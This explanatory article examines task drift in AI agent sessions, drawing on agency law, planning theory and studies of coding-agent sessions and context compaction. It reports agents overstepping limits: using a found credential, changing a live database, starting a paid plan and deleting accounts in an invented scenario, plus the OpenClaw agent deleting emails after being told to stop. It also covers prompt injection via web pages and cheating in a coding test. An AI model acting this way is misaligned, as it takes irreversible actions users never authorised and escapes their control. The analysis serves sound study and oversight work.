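# Task drift and compound tasks within a single AI agent session

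## Sessions, tasks, steps and actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does work by operating other software, for example to read files, run commands, fill in forms and send messages. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers, compare products and handle office paperwork. A single run of an agent often covers more than one kind of work. A debugging job can end with a change to a live server, a search for a product can end in an order, and a support chat can end with an altered account. Sometimes the person in charge wanted all of that work. In other cases, called task drift, the agent has moved on to a different kind of work from the one requested, without a new request from anyone entitled to make one. Telling these cases apart requires terms for both the software and the permissions around it.

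### The model, the loop and the harness

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's work, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. A loop turns it into an agent. The model receives a request and a list of tools, and writes a call to one of them, such as a command that runs a set of tests. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, attended a workshop where Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, summarized this as "models using tools in a loop".

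Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal, whereas older automation followed a fixed script. In its example, an agent files expenses from a business trip. It transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent does not know what the cap is. It might pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Nobody planned that step or mentioned the shared drive in the request; the agent proposed it in response to the result of the previous call. An agent that could not extend its plan in this way would get stuck when something unexpected happened, but each extension is also an opportunity to drift from the original task.

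The harness is the software around the model that runs tool calls, keeps the history and applies permission rules. Anthropic's own documents use the word differently. *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses it only for the instructions and guardrails and counts the tools separately, while *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, uses it for the whole layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. The wider sense is more useful for questions about limits, because the harness can block a call whatever the model has written, while a rule in the model's instructions works only as long as the model follows it.

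### What a session holds

A session is one continuous run of an agent with a shared conversation history. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a file as it works, and the model's context also includes the contents of opened files, command output and any standing instructions for the project. A new session starts without the old conversation, though saved notes can carry over. A user can also reopen an old session and add to its history.

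Whatever enters the history is available to later work in the session. A password that the agent reads in a file during one job may still be in the history, in plain text, when the next job begins. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, a process called context compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and it advises users to put lasting rules in a project file instead. An instruction typed in the first minute, such as "Leave the live database alone", could be lost this way.

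### Tasks, steps and actions

A task is a piece of work that someone asks the agent to do. A user can make several requests before closing a session, so one session can hold several tasks. Within a task, a step is a series of actions that serves one subgoal. An action is a single tool call with its arguments, such as a shell command or a payment request.

An example in the guide to Claude Code shows the nesting. When asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. The request is the task. Running the tests, reading the errors, and finding and reading the files make up a diagnostic step. The edit is a repair step, and the second test run is a checking step. Each step takes at least one action, and a search through a large codebase may take dozens.

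An action's effect depends on the command's arguments as well as the command itself. A command that adds a column to a database changes whichever database is at the address it is given. Someone who reads only the command's name cannot tell whether it will change a test database or a live one. The user also cannot undo every action. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit. These snapshots do not cover changes to remote systems, which Anthropic says include databases and deployments (releases of software to the machines that run it).

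A task class is a kind of work, such as debugging, purchasing or account administration, used to specify what an agent may do in a given deployment. Each tool call leaves a log entry, but task classes do not, because people define them and their definitions differ. One company may treat a small database change as an ordinary part of debugging, while another may reserve all such changes for a database team.

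### Access, authority and grants

An agent's access is what its tools and credentials technically allow it to do, and its authority is what the person it acts for has permitted. Apart from any approval rules in the harness, Claude Code can run any command that its user could type. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about coding agents in general. Whatever the model outputs runs with the full power of the user's account, whether the model was following the user, the result of a tool call or a downloaded file. Approval prompts and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs) limit that power from outside the model. A developer who asks an agent to repair a test authorizes, explicitly or by implication, only some of what the developer's account can do.

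The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies, gives an example of the same gap. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider with no special rights asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, even though the insider has no authority to order the logs' deletion.

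The literature uses "authority" and "access" loosely. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital media and communications, gives "authority" as another name for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions make possible, which is access. Li and colleagues use the word in much the same way. The distinction matters because an out-of-scope action is one that the agent could perform but that the request did not authorise, either expressly or by implication.

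Authority often rests on a sentence of ordinary speech, which two people can read differently a week later. A grant is a firmer, recorded permission that specifies which operations the agent may perform, on which objects, and for how long. "May alter tables in the staging database until six this evening" could serve as a grant, while "sort out the checkout" is too vague because it specifies none of these. IMDA recommends similar permissions that are narrow in scope, tied to a period or a session, and no wider than those of the human who gives them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want expiry timers and a record of each delegation from one agent to another.

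Under the principle of least privilege, the standard rule for deciding how much access to grant, a program should hold only the permissions it needs to do its job. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), a working note on an early time-sharing operating system, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer extended it, arguing that designers should rule out potential as well as actual unnecessary connections between parts of a system. On that view, it is a fault for an agent to hold a credential at all if it never uses it.

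Agents in companies mostly fail this test, according to Noyan (2026) in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Employers typically set up an agent like an employee's computer, with a fixed set of credentials for everything the role might require, whatever the current task. Noyan estimated the excess using 100 written tasks from an imaginary company and fifteen possible permissions, weighted by risk. The baseline was an agent that holds all fifteen for every task. Limiting permissions to those each department's role allows removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small model that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 23% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. In practice, those tasks would fail or someone would have to request more permissions. The study compared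 lists of permissions without running a live agent, so the percentages are best read as a sign that roles allow far more than individual tasks need.

Operators who limit an agent to certain classes of task do so for much the same reason that carmakers limit a self-driving system to certain roads, which is that nobody can test the system everywhere. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the carmaker must show that the vehicle is safe within stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to the driver. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a system for access-controlled freeways only, in slow traffic and fair weather. Similarly, an operator who has tested an agent only on debugging has very little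 evidence about how it handles refunds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to agents, includes the use case in the domain, and proposes that an agent halt, refuse or escalate when a request falls outside it. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, already sorts its internal IT requests in a similar way. Its agent handles password resets alone, diagnoses failed connections but waits for an engineer to approve the fix, and does not touch releases to live systems. The boundary is harder to see for agents than for cars, because nothing as visible as a freeway exit ramp marks where debugging turns into database administration.

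### An invented session

The following session is invented. A developer works for an online shop, where an automatic test places a trial order to check that the checkout works. The test has begun to fail, so the developer opens a session with a coding agent and asks it to fix the failing checkout test. The agent has a terminal, a web browser and a credential for the staging database, which is a copy of the live database for trying out changes.

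1. The agent reads the error logs and the checkout code. Task class: debugging.
2. It finds that the code expects a column which the database does not have. Task class: debugging.
3. It edits a migration file, a script that changes the structure of a database, so that the script will add the column. Task class: software development, or still debugging if the operator draws that class broadly.
4. It runs the migration on the staging copy. Task class: database administration.
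5. The staging credential fails before the migration finishes. The agent finds another database credential in a configuration file and uses it. Task class: credential management.
6. The second credential opens the live database, and the change reaches the system that customers are using. Task class: database administration, now on live infrastructure.
7. The developer asks for a comparison of monitoring services, which watch a website and raise an alarm when it breaks. The agent reads about several and compares them. Task class: product research.
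8. The agent starts a paid plan with one of the services. Task class: purchasing.
9. It hands "tidy up test accounts" to a subagent, a second agent that it starts to carry out part of the work. Task class: account administration, by delegation.
10. The subagent deletes customer accounts. Task class: account administration.

Hardly anyone would object to the first two steps. A strict reader might object to step 3 because the developer asked for a working test and the agent started redesigning a table. But the test fails because the column is missing. Step 4 uses the developer's own credential, and a staging copy is meant for trying out changes. However, other people may be relying on that copy, and the developer did not mention running anything on it.

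Step 5 is probably where most readers first object. The agent had access to the second credential, since it could read the file and the password worked. Its authority to use that credential is less clear, because the developer had supplied only the first. But the configuration file belonged to the project the agent was there to repair, and a human colleague in a hurry might have done the same without hesitating. A reader who accepts step 5 will need a different objection to step 6, because the migration is the same as in step 4 and only its destination has changed.

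The second request raises the question again. The developer asked for a comparison, and by step 8 the shop owes money, though trying the paid version might have improved the comparison. No request mentions accounts, so some readers will object at step 9. Others will regard the accounts as leftovers from checkout tests, which a conscientious worker would clear away, and won't object until step 10. By then the instruction has passed to another agent, which may have no record of the conversation. In Claude Code, a subagent starts with an empty history unless it begins as a copy of its parent's. The fault could lie in the four words the agent received, in how it interpreted them, or in its ability to delete a customer's account.

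## Compound tasks and successive tasks

A session can include several kinds of work without anyone overstepping. A compound task is a single request that requires more than one kind of work, as when repairing a test means changing a database. Successive tasks are requests that a user makes one after another in the same session, and they may be unrelated. In the checkout session, the developer's request is enough to justify the comparison of monitoring services in step 7. The database change in steps 3 to 6 is harder to judge because the developer asked only for a working test, and whether the change was justified depends on how much that request covers.

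### How a request breaks down into steps

In automated planning, hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is a formal account of how a large job turns into executable actions. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) represents it as a tree. The leaves are primitive tasks, which a machine can execute directly, and the inner nodes are compound tasks, which it must first break down using methods. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019) writes a method as a pair (c, tn), where c is a compound task and tn is a network of subtasks that may replace it. The subtasks keep its place in the order, so if a repair must come before the final test run, every part of the repair must too.

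*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines a planning problem as a domain, a starting state and a sequence of tasks. The domain contains the available actions and methods. The planner takes the tasks in order, replaces each compound task with the subtasks of a suitable method, and does the same to those subtasks until it is left with only a sequence of actions, which is the plan.

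"Fix the failing checkout test" might break down into finding the cause, removing it and rerunning the test. The agent could remove the cause in at least two ways. It could change the checkout code so that it no longer needs the missing column, or it could add the column by editing the migration file and running it on whichever database the test uses. Only adding the column takes the work into database administration. Planners call any task compound if it is not yet an action, so removing the cause is compound in their sense. Here the term covers only requests that need steps from more than one task class, so whether a request is compound can depend on the method the agent picks.

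How far to break down a task is also a choice. Running a migration can count as one action, even though the file may contain dozens of database statements. Some older planners did not sharply separate actions from compound tasks. SIPE-2 used a single structure for both, according to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014).

A planner of this kind can hardly take a stray step, because people write its methods beforehand and every action must follow from a requested task through those methods. A language model without such methods breaks the task down as it works and revises the breakdown after each tool result, so it can fit almost any step under some parent task. For example, it could put deleting test accounts under "leave the test environment clean", and put that under "fix the checkout test". The tree shows how a step connects to the request, but someone still has to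 decide whether the requester would accept that connection.

### Necessary, incidental and merely helpful steps

Courts have long had to make that decision about people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Both parties are persons, so the definition does not make software anyone's legal agent, but the way courts interpret instructions carries over to AI agents.

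Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* prints in full, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply. That authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and any circumstances the agent has notice of.

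Someone told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. An auctioneer may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things. Open Casebook also sets a harder exercise, in which a family authorizes one member to settle a lawsuit with a tenant who cuts timber on the family's land. The question is whether this alone allows her to transfer the land to the tenant. The transfer might well end the dispute, but it is hard to believe that the relatives agreed to it by asking for a settlement.

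Incidental authority can still reach quite far. In *Dye v. Tamko*, homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles, and the packaging carried purchase terms that included an arbitration clause. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that a US federal appeals court held the homeowners to those terms because accepting them was incidental to the roofers' job. The court cited a comment in the Restatement which assumes that a principal who wants something done also wants the agent to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way".

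An express limit can override this assumption. According to Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on international commercial law, an agent has authority for all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes unless there are clear signs of a more limited grant. A developer who writes "fix the test, but don't touch the schema" has given such a sign, so the agent can't justify a schema change on the grounds that it would work.

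These rules suggest sorting an agent's steps into necessary, incidental, and merely helpful ones. A step is necessary if the agent cannot complete the request without it or some equivalent. It is incidental if it is usually part of the job but the agent could manage without it, such as backing up a database before a migration. It is merely helpful if the user might welcome it but neither the request nor ordinary practice calls for it, such as upgrading the test library while repairing one test. The request does not authorize merely helpful steps, so the agent should propose them and wait for approval.

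Agents sometimes start further work without waiting for the user to ask. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes in which developers visibly corrected or objected to an agent's work. In 10.20% of them, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative, for example by treating a question as permission to change code.

The analogy is weakest here, because the line between incidental and merely helpful steps depends on custom. Auctioneering has settled customs that a court can look up, but coding agents are recent, and development teams differ about whether a bug fix should come with a new test, a tidier function or a note in the documentation. Until an operator writes its customs down, two reasonable developers may disagree about whether a step is incidental or merely helpful.

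### Purpose as a place in a plan

Privacy rules raise a similar problem, since many allow the use of personal data only for certain purposes. A hospital auditor may have to decide whether a physician opened a patient's record for treatment or for some other reason. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) proposed in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

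In the main example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns. The practice has a new technique for finding bone damage. The physician says the referral was for diagnosis, but the auditor suspects it was for profit. The diagnosis that followed does not prove the physician's claim, because the X-ray may have shown the problem clearly enough to make the referral unnecessary.

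Requiring the referral to be necessary would be too strict, however. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, neither referral is necessary, yet whichever one the physician chooses is plainly for diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, non-redundancy. The auditor counts an action as non-redundant if removing only that action would stop the sequence from reaching the goal. The order of events also matters. The practice works only on X-rays, so sending the record before taking one could not have been for diagnosis.

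The formal version uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It contains a set of states, a set of actions, the probability t of reaching each state after each action, and a reward r that measures how well the purpose is served. The value of following plan σ from state q is:

V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)

This is the reward for the next action plus the expected value of everything after it, summed over the possible next states q′ and discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. An action is for the purpose if it belongs to a plan that maximizes this value and contains no redundant actions. Because plans are judged by expected value, an action can be for a purpose even when it fails, just as a scan is still for diagnosis when its result is inconclusive.

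The test is better at ruling purposes out than at confirming them. If no optimal plan for treatment includes the referral, the auditor can conclude that it was not for treatment. If some optimal plan does include it, the auditor can conclude only that it could have been for treatment, since a physician interested in profit might have made the same referral. Someone reading an agent's log is in much the same position. The agent may also have written down a plan, which is useful evidence but may not match whatever produced the action.

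The simple form of the test also treats some careful work as redundant. After a successful migration, the checkout test would pass even without a backup, so by this standard the backup was not "for" the repair. Agency law would cover it as ordinary practice. The formal version can include the backup if the reward accounts for lost data as well as failing tests. But then the answer depends on which of the developer's unstated concerns the auditor puts into the reward, and choosing them is close to asking what a reasonable person would have understood.

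### Steps 3 to 6 of the checkout session

Step 3, the edit to the migration file, passes both tests. The edit was not strictly necessary, because the agent could have changed the checkout code instead. But as with the choice between two specialists, one of the two repairs has to happen, and without the edit this plan leaves the test failing. Editing a migration file is also the ordinary way to add a column in a project that keeps such files. The verdict would change if the agent had read a note explaining that a colleague removed the column on purpose, because the agent would then have reason to think the developer wants the code changed instead.

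Whether step 4 is part of the repair depends on which database the test uses. If the test uses the staging copy, it cannot pass until the migration has run there. If the test builds its own temporary database, running the migration on the staging copy adds nothing to the repair, and only the team's habits could justify it.

The two tests give different results at step 5. The staging credential has failed and the migration is unfinished, so the plan needs a working credential. Using the second one is therefore non-redundant, and its purpose is to fix the test. That does not make it permitted, just as a hospital may forbid a referral that really was for treatment. Under agency law, permission depends on what the developer's conduct implied, and the developer supplied one credential for one database. When a credential stops working, a careful worker would usually ask before looking for another,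 because someone may have withdrawn it deliberately.

One could reasonably reply that the project's code presumably uses the second credential in normal operation, so the developer may have made it available by opening the project to the agent. This argument would be stronger if the agent had only run that code. Instead, it took the password from the configuration file to use in its own command, which probably falls outside the request, although a team that is less strict about credentials might disagree.

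If the test runs on staging, changing the live database in step 6 could not make it pass. But the agent may have mistaken the second credential for another staging credential, in which case it was still planning to repair the test. Tschantz and colleagues require a non-zero probability that the action will serve the purpose. The command had a good chance of doing so given what the agent believed about the system, but none given how the system actually worked.

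Under agency law, whether the mistake was reasonable depends on what the agent had notice of. If the word "production" appeared beside the password, the mistake was unreasonable and the agent had no authority. If nothing in the file distinguished the live database from the staging one, the mistake might have been reasonable, and the agent might count as having acted within its authority. A standard based on the agent's understanding can help assign blame afterwards, but it does not prevent the agent from running the command on the live database.

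Suppose instead that the checkout test runs against the live site. Changing the live database would then make the test pass, so step 6 would have a place in the plan. Most developers would still be alarmed to learn that an agent asked to fix a test had altered the system their customers were using. Like the transfer of the family's land, the change would be an effective way to reach the goal but far too large to infer from the request. An implied step must therefore have a place in the plan and be of a size and kind that the requester would expect.

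### What a single label hides

People who study or supervise sessions often label each request with a single type of work. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, did this at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. A language model assigned each user message to one of 16 task types, choosing the "dominant actionable intent" when a message contained several requests. Under their definitions, repairing a failing test counts as fixing a bug or debugging, while running a command, query or deployment counts as execution. The developer's first message in the checkout session would be labeled a bug fix, and the labels would not mention a migration or a live database.

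In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted developers' messages into 20 categories, allowing more than one label per message. They gave 29.87% of messages multiple labels. Among requests to operate tools in the development environment, such as starting a server or installing a package, 49.99% also had another label. If each message could have only one label, up to half of these tool requests could be counted only as requests to write code or as fault reports. The JetBrains categories are different, so the figure does not apply to them exactly, but missing these requests matters because they are the most likely to change something outside the code.

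Multiple labels capture only the intentions the user wrote down. "Fix the failing checkout test" expresses one intention under either scheme, and steps 3 to 6 all follow from it without further instructions from the developer. An operator who set permissions by the label would have to either refuse a migration that the bug fix needs or allow database changes during every bug fix. Noyan's permission predictor, which also worked from task descriptions, sometimes withheld a permission that the task needed.

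Slinko and colleagues warn that a test set matched to the overall frequencies of requests will contain very few examples of rare requests such as destructive commands, and they advise testing these separately.

### Successive tasks in recorded coding sessions

The best evidence on how users combine and sequence requests comes from programming. Slinko and colleagues collected 4,782 sessions, containing roughly 14,000 user messages, from people using JetBrains editors in their everyday work. The user sent a single message in 50.9% of the sessions and three or more in 33%. A single-message session cannot contain successive tasks, so if the agent moved between kinds of work in one, either the request was compound or the agent extended it without authority.

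Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%. The rest were questions, planning, code review and other types. In SWE-Bench Pro, a common test of coding agents, bug fixes and new features account for 93.8% of tasks. Slinko and colleagues conclude that users switch between types throughout a session.

A change in message type does not always mean a new task, though. A developer might report a bug, ask how the checkout code works and then write "run the tests", which are three types of message about one task. The JetBrains classifier labeled each message without the surrounding conversation, so it could not distinguish a new task from another stage of the old one.

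The labels are also noisy. Slinko and colleagues had three models label the same 100 sessions, and on average two models agreed on 76.1% of the labels. There were no human labels to measure accuracy against. To see how this could affect a count of switches, suppose a model is right with probability p, its errors are independent, and two wrong labels never match. Two models then agree only when both are right, so p² = 0.761 and p is about 0.87.

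Suppose two neighbouring messages belong to the same type. The classifier gives them the same label only if it labels both correctly, which again has a probability of 0.761. In the other 23.9% of cases, the labels show a false switch. In a session of three messages of one type, the chance of at least one false switch is 1 − p³, or about 34%.

The true rate could be higher or lower than this. Neighbouring messages tend to resemble each other, so a classifier may make the same mistake on both, which creates no false switch. But models may also give the same wrong label, in which case 76.1% agreement overstates their accuracy. An error will occasionally hide a real switch. The JetBrains data are therefore good evidence that users ask for many kinds of help within a session, but much weaker evidence of how often they start a new task.

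Sessions from three public sources look different. Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to 1,000 sessions from each, and the share with at least three messages was 52% in SpecStory, 59% in DataClaw and 70% in SWE-chat. SpecStory, which consists of chats exported from code editors, came closest to the JetBrains pattern but had more planning. Execution and short operational messages dominated DataClaw, a set of logs shared by volunteers, while execution and planning dominated SWE-chat. The sources differ in their products, users and collection methods, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrast. An operator would have to measure its own sessions before assuming that one session usually means one task.

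Tasks can also outlast sessions. *Programming by Chat* covers 11,579 sessions and 74,998 messages from 899 developers who used the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot and saved their chats in public repositories. The median session had three messages and the longest had 156. Tang and colleagues compared the last message of each session with the first message of the next session in the same repository. They measured lift, which is how much more likely a kind of message is after a message of a given kind. A lift of 1 means no connection.

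Developers tended to continue the same kind of work from one session to the next, but messages that relied on the earlier conversation did not tend to carry over. After a complaint that an error had persisted, another such complaint was 5.19 times as likely as usual within the same session, but only 1.19 times as likely across a session break. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that developers start new sessions more to clear the history than to change tasks.

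The interpretation is plausible, and some developers in the data asked the assistant to write a prompt for the next chat so that the work could continue there. But the measure is indirect. Two sessions can both consist of small code changes yet concern unrelated features, and a developer who often pastes error logs will produce a lift above 1 whatever the task. If the interpretation is right, a limit that ends with the session may expire in the middle of a task.

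Some long sessions probably contain several tasks. Tang and colleagues grouped the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages by their sequence of message types. One group, which made up 18.42% of these sessions, had a median of 27 messages per session and mixed building, debugging and checking, often across several areas of work. In the whole collection, opening messages were about twice as long as later ones and more often set rules for the agent, so a user who adds a second task late in a session is likely to say less about it than about the first. In the checkout session, the developer may assume that an opening instruction about the live database still applies when they ask for the product comparison. Unless context compaction has already removed that instruction, the agent has to infer whether it still applies.

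*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measures changed goals more directly. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from developers who had agreed to public logging. A language model read a timeline of each session and assigned the user one of four descriptions. The user was a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code and in 8.0% of other sessions. The model's instructions made an exception for goals that were clearly sub-tasks of one coherent objective, which should keep most compound tasks out of the count.

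These low percentages do not show that successive tasks are rare. The description centres on users who reverse or redirect their earlier instructions, which a developer does not do by finishing one job and then requesting another. Each session also received only its dominant description, so a demanding user who changed direction once might be counted only as demanding. When Baumann and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels for 100 sessions, 69 matched. With an error rate that high, an estimate of 5 to 8% could be off by a large factor.

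All of these user studies concern programming, and their labels describe what people typed, so they do not show how many task classes the agent's own actions crossed. SWE-chat records about 2 million tool calls, but its measure of changed goals covers only the user. The figures also do not carry over to customer support, purchasing or office administration, where a typical session may look quite different.

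### Unfinished tasks in one conversation

Successive tasks can overlap. A developer may leave a repair half done, ask about something else and return to the repair later. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how such interruptions affect coding agents. They built 200 main tasks from the histories of 19 Python projects and split each into a series of requests. Each agent did every main task twice, once in a session with only that task's requests and once in a session where requests for four other unfinished tasks from the same project came in between.

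The main task had the same wording and tests in both sessions. Each task had its own copy of the project's files, so work on one could not overwrite work on another. The other tasks could interfere with the main task mainly through the conversation history.

All seven agents solved fewer main tasks when the tasks were interleaved. The share solved fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points (range 6.0 to 15.0). Claude Opus 5, which did best without interruptions, dropped from 53.5% to 41.5%. The average loss was 8.1 points when the interrupting tasks concerned files in the same directories as the main task and 14.9 points when they concerned files elsewhere. The two groups contained different main tasks, so distance in the code may not be the cause of this difference.

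Agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done. In one session, an agent was asked to submit its work on the main task but planned to collect changes from all the tasks' folders. A mistake like this can lead an agent to exceed a request even when the user authorized every task in the session.

The test was harder than most working days. A typical interleaved session contained 22 requests and 15 changes of folder, and Chang and colleagues chose the main tasks partly based on the results of earlier runs. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the smaller losses could be partly due to chance, although all seven went in the same direction. The study also provides little evidence about users who finish one task before starting the next.

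Chang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a module that selects the parts of the history relevant to the current task and keeps a short record of each task's requirements and progress. In interleaved sessions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score rose from 31.5% to 47.0% and GLM-5.3's from 43.0% to 48.5%, both within one percentage point of their uninterrupted results. The module first identifies which task each new message belongs to. When its confidence falls below 0.8, it gives the model the whole history instead.

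## Task drift and its four causes

Task drift occurs when an agent's work moves outside the task classes a request calls for, without a new request from someone entitled to make one. A request calls for every class it names or implies, so a compound task is not drift. In the checkout session, repairing the test implies editing the migration file, even if the operator classifies that edit as software development. Comparing monitoring services does not imply buying one, so the agent drifts at step 8, when it starts a paid plan.

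A user who changes their mind can move the work just as far. If the developer had read the comparison and written "start the cheapest one", the purchase would have been a new task rather than drift. But a request only creates a new task if the person is entitled to make it. An agent that changes a stranger's account because a customer in a support chat asked is still drifting.

An agent can also make a mistake while staying within its task, such as adding the missing column with the wrong data type. Such mistakes can lead to drift later, for instance if the agent believes a live credential is a staging one.

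An agent can act out of scope without drifting, although drift always involves out-of-scope actions. If the developer really had asked the agent to tidy up test accounts, deleting customer accounts would be out of scope but still account administration, so it would not be drift. The number of drifts counted therefore depends on how broadly an operator defines its classes. Most of the experiments below measure forbidden actions or abandoned goals rather than drift itself, so they are better evidence of why agents drift than of how often they do.

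### Injected instructions

"Task drift" first had a narrower meaning. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used it for a model's deviation from the user's instructions caused by instructions in outside text. For example, a user might ask for a summary of search results, one of which contains an instruction to do something else. The model receives the request and the search results as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted even harmless deviations because their concern was the instruction's source. In the checkout session, a web page about a monitoring service might say that assistants must start a plan before quoting prices, and the agent might comply.

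Their detection method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They recorded the activations at the end of the user's request, recorded them again after the model had also read the outside text, and subtracted:

Δ = Act(request + outside text) − Act(request)

A simple classifier then learned to tell whether a difference came from clean text or from text with a planted instruction. The planted instructions in the training data were ordinary questions and chores, while the test data included malicious ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues scored the classifier by ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned example above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifier reached at least 0.99 on all six models they tried. On a harder private set, with longer documents, several languages and subtler wording, it scored 0.934, against 0.959 for a commercial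 detector trained on similar data. Retraining the classifier on such data raised its score to 0.989.

The signal was about as strong when the model ignored the planted instruction as when it carried it out. The method can therefore warn that a model has registered an instruction, but it doesn't detect whether the agent's behavior has changed. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a closed model usually lack. A classifier trained on planted instructions may well miss an agent that buys a subscription on its own initiative.

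Researchers have since studied drift without an attacker, often under other names such as "goal drift" and "overeager" action. Abdelnabi later co-supervised a 2026 study that examined written summaries, instead of activations, to understand how agents lose legitimate instructions.

### Lost constraints

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes a screenshot in which the agent carries on after she wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy"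 inbox, and that she later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

According to Yue, her real inbox was big enough to trigger context compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent would then have had only the task of clearing the inbox. This is plausible, but it rests on her account alone, and she had doubts about part of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she ordered it to stop deleting. Perhaps the harness did not pass those orders to the model in time.

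Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with a different model. Their agent reviewed an inbox under the rule "don't act until I tell you to", and the harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A scripted message then told the agent to continue, but did not give it permission to delete anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails afterwards.

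The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the rule remained (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions. Losing the rule seems to have caused most of the deletions, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the rule in its context.

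*The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared summaries of an agent's history that kept the limits on its actions with summaries that omitted them. Agents overstepped in 0% of runs when the summary kept the limits and in 87% when it omitted them, which suggests that losing the limits, rather than shortening the history, makes agents less careful.

The share of rules that survive compaction varies widely. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and found that summaries kept an average of 17% of them across the compaction methods tested. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open models as summarizers, and their constraints often had little to do with the surrounding conversation, so the real sessions are probably the better guide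 for coding agents.

Even there, the losses fell mainly on the instructions that matter most for drift. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what is forbidden. The agent can also recover a forgotten feature by rereading its own code, but an instruction like "leave the live database alone" may exist only in the conversation.

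Repeated compaction makes this worse because each summary draws on the one before. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Lost rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first compaction.

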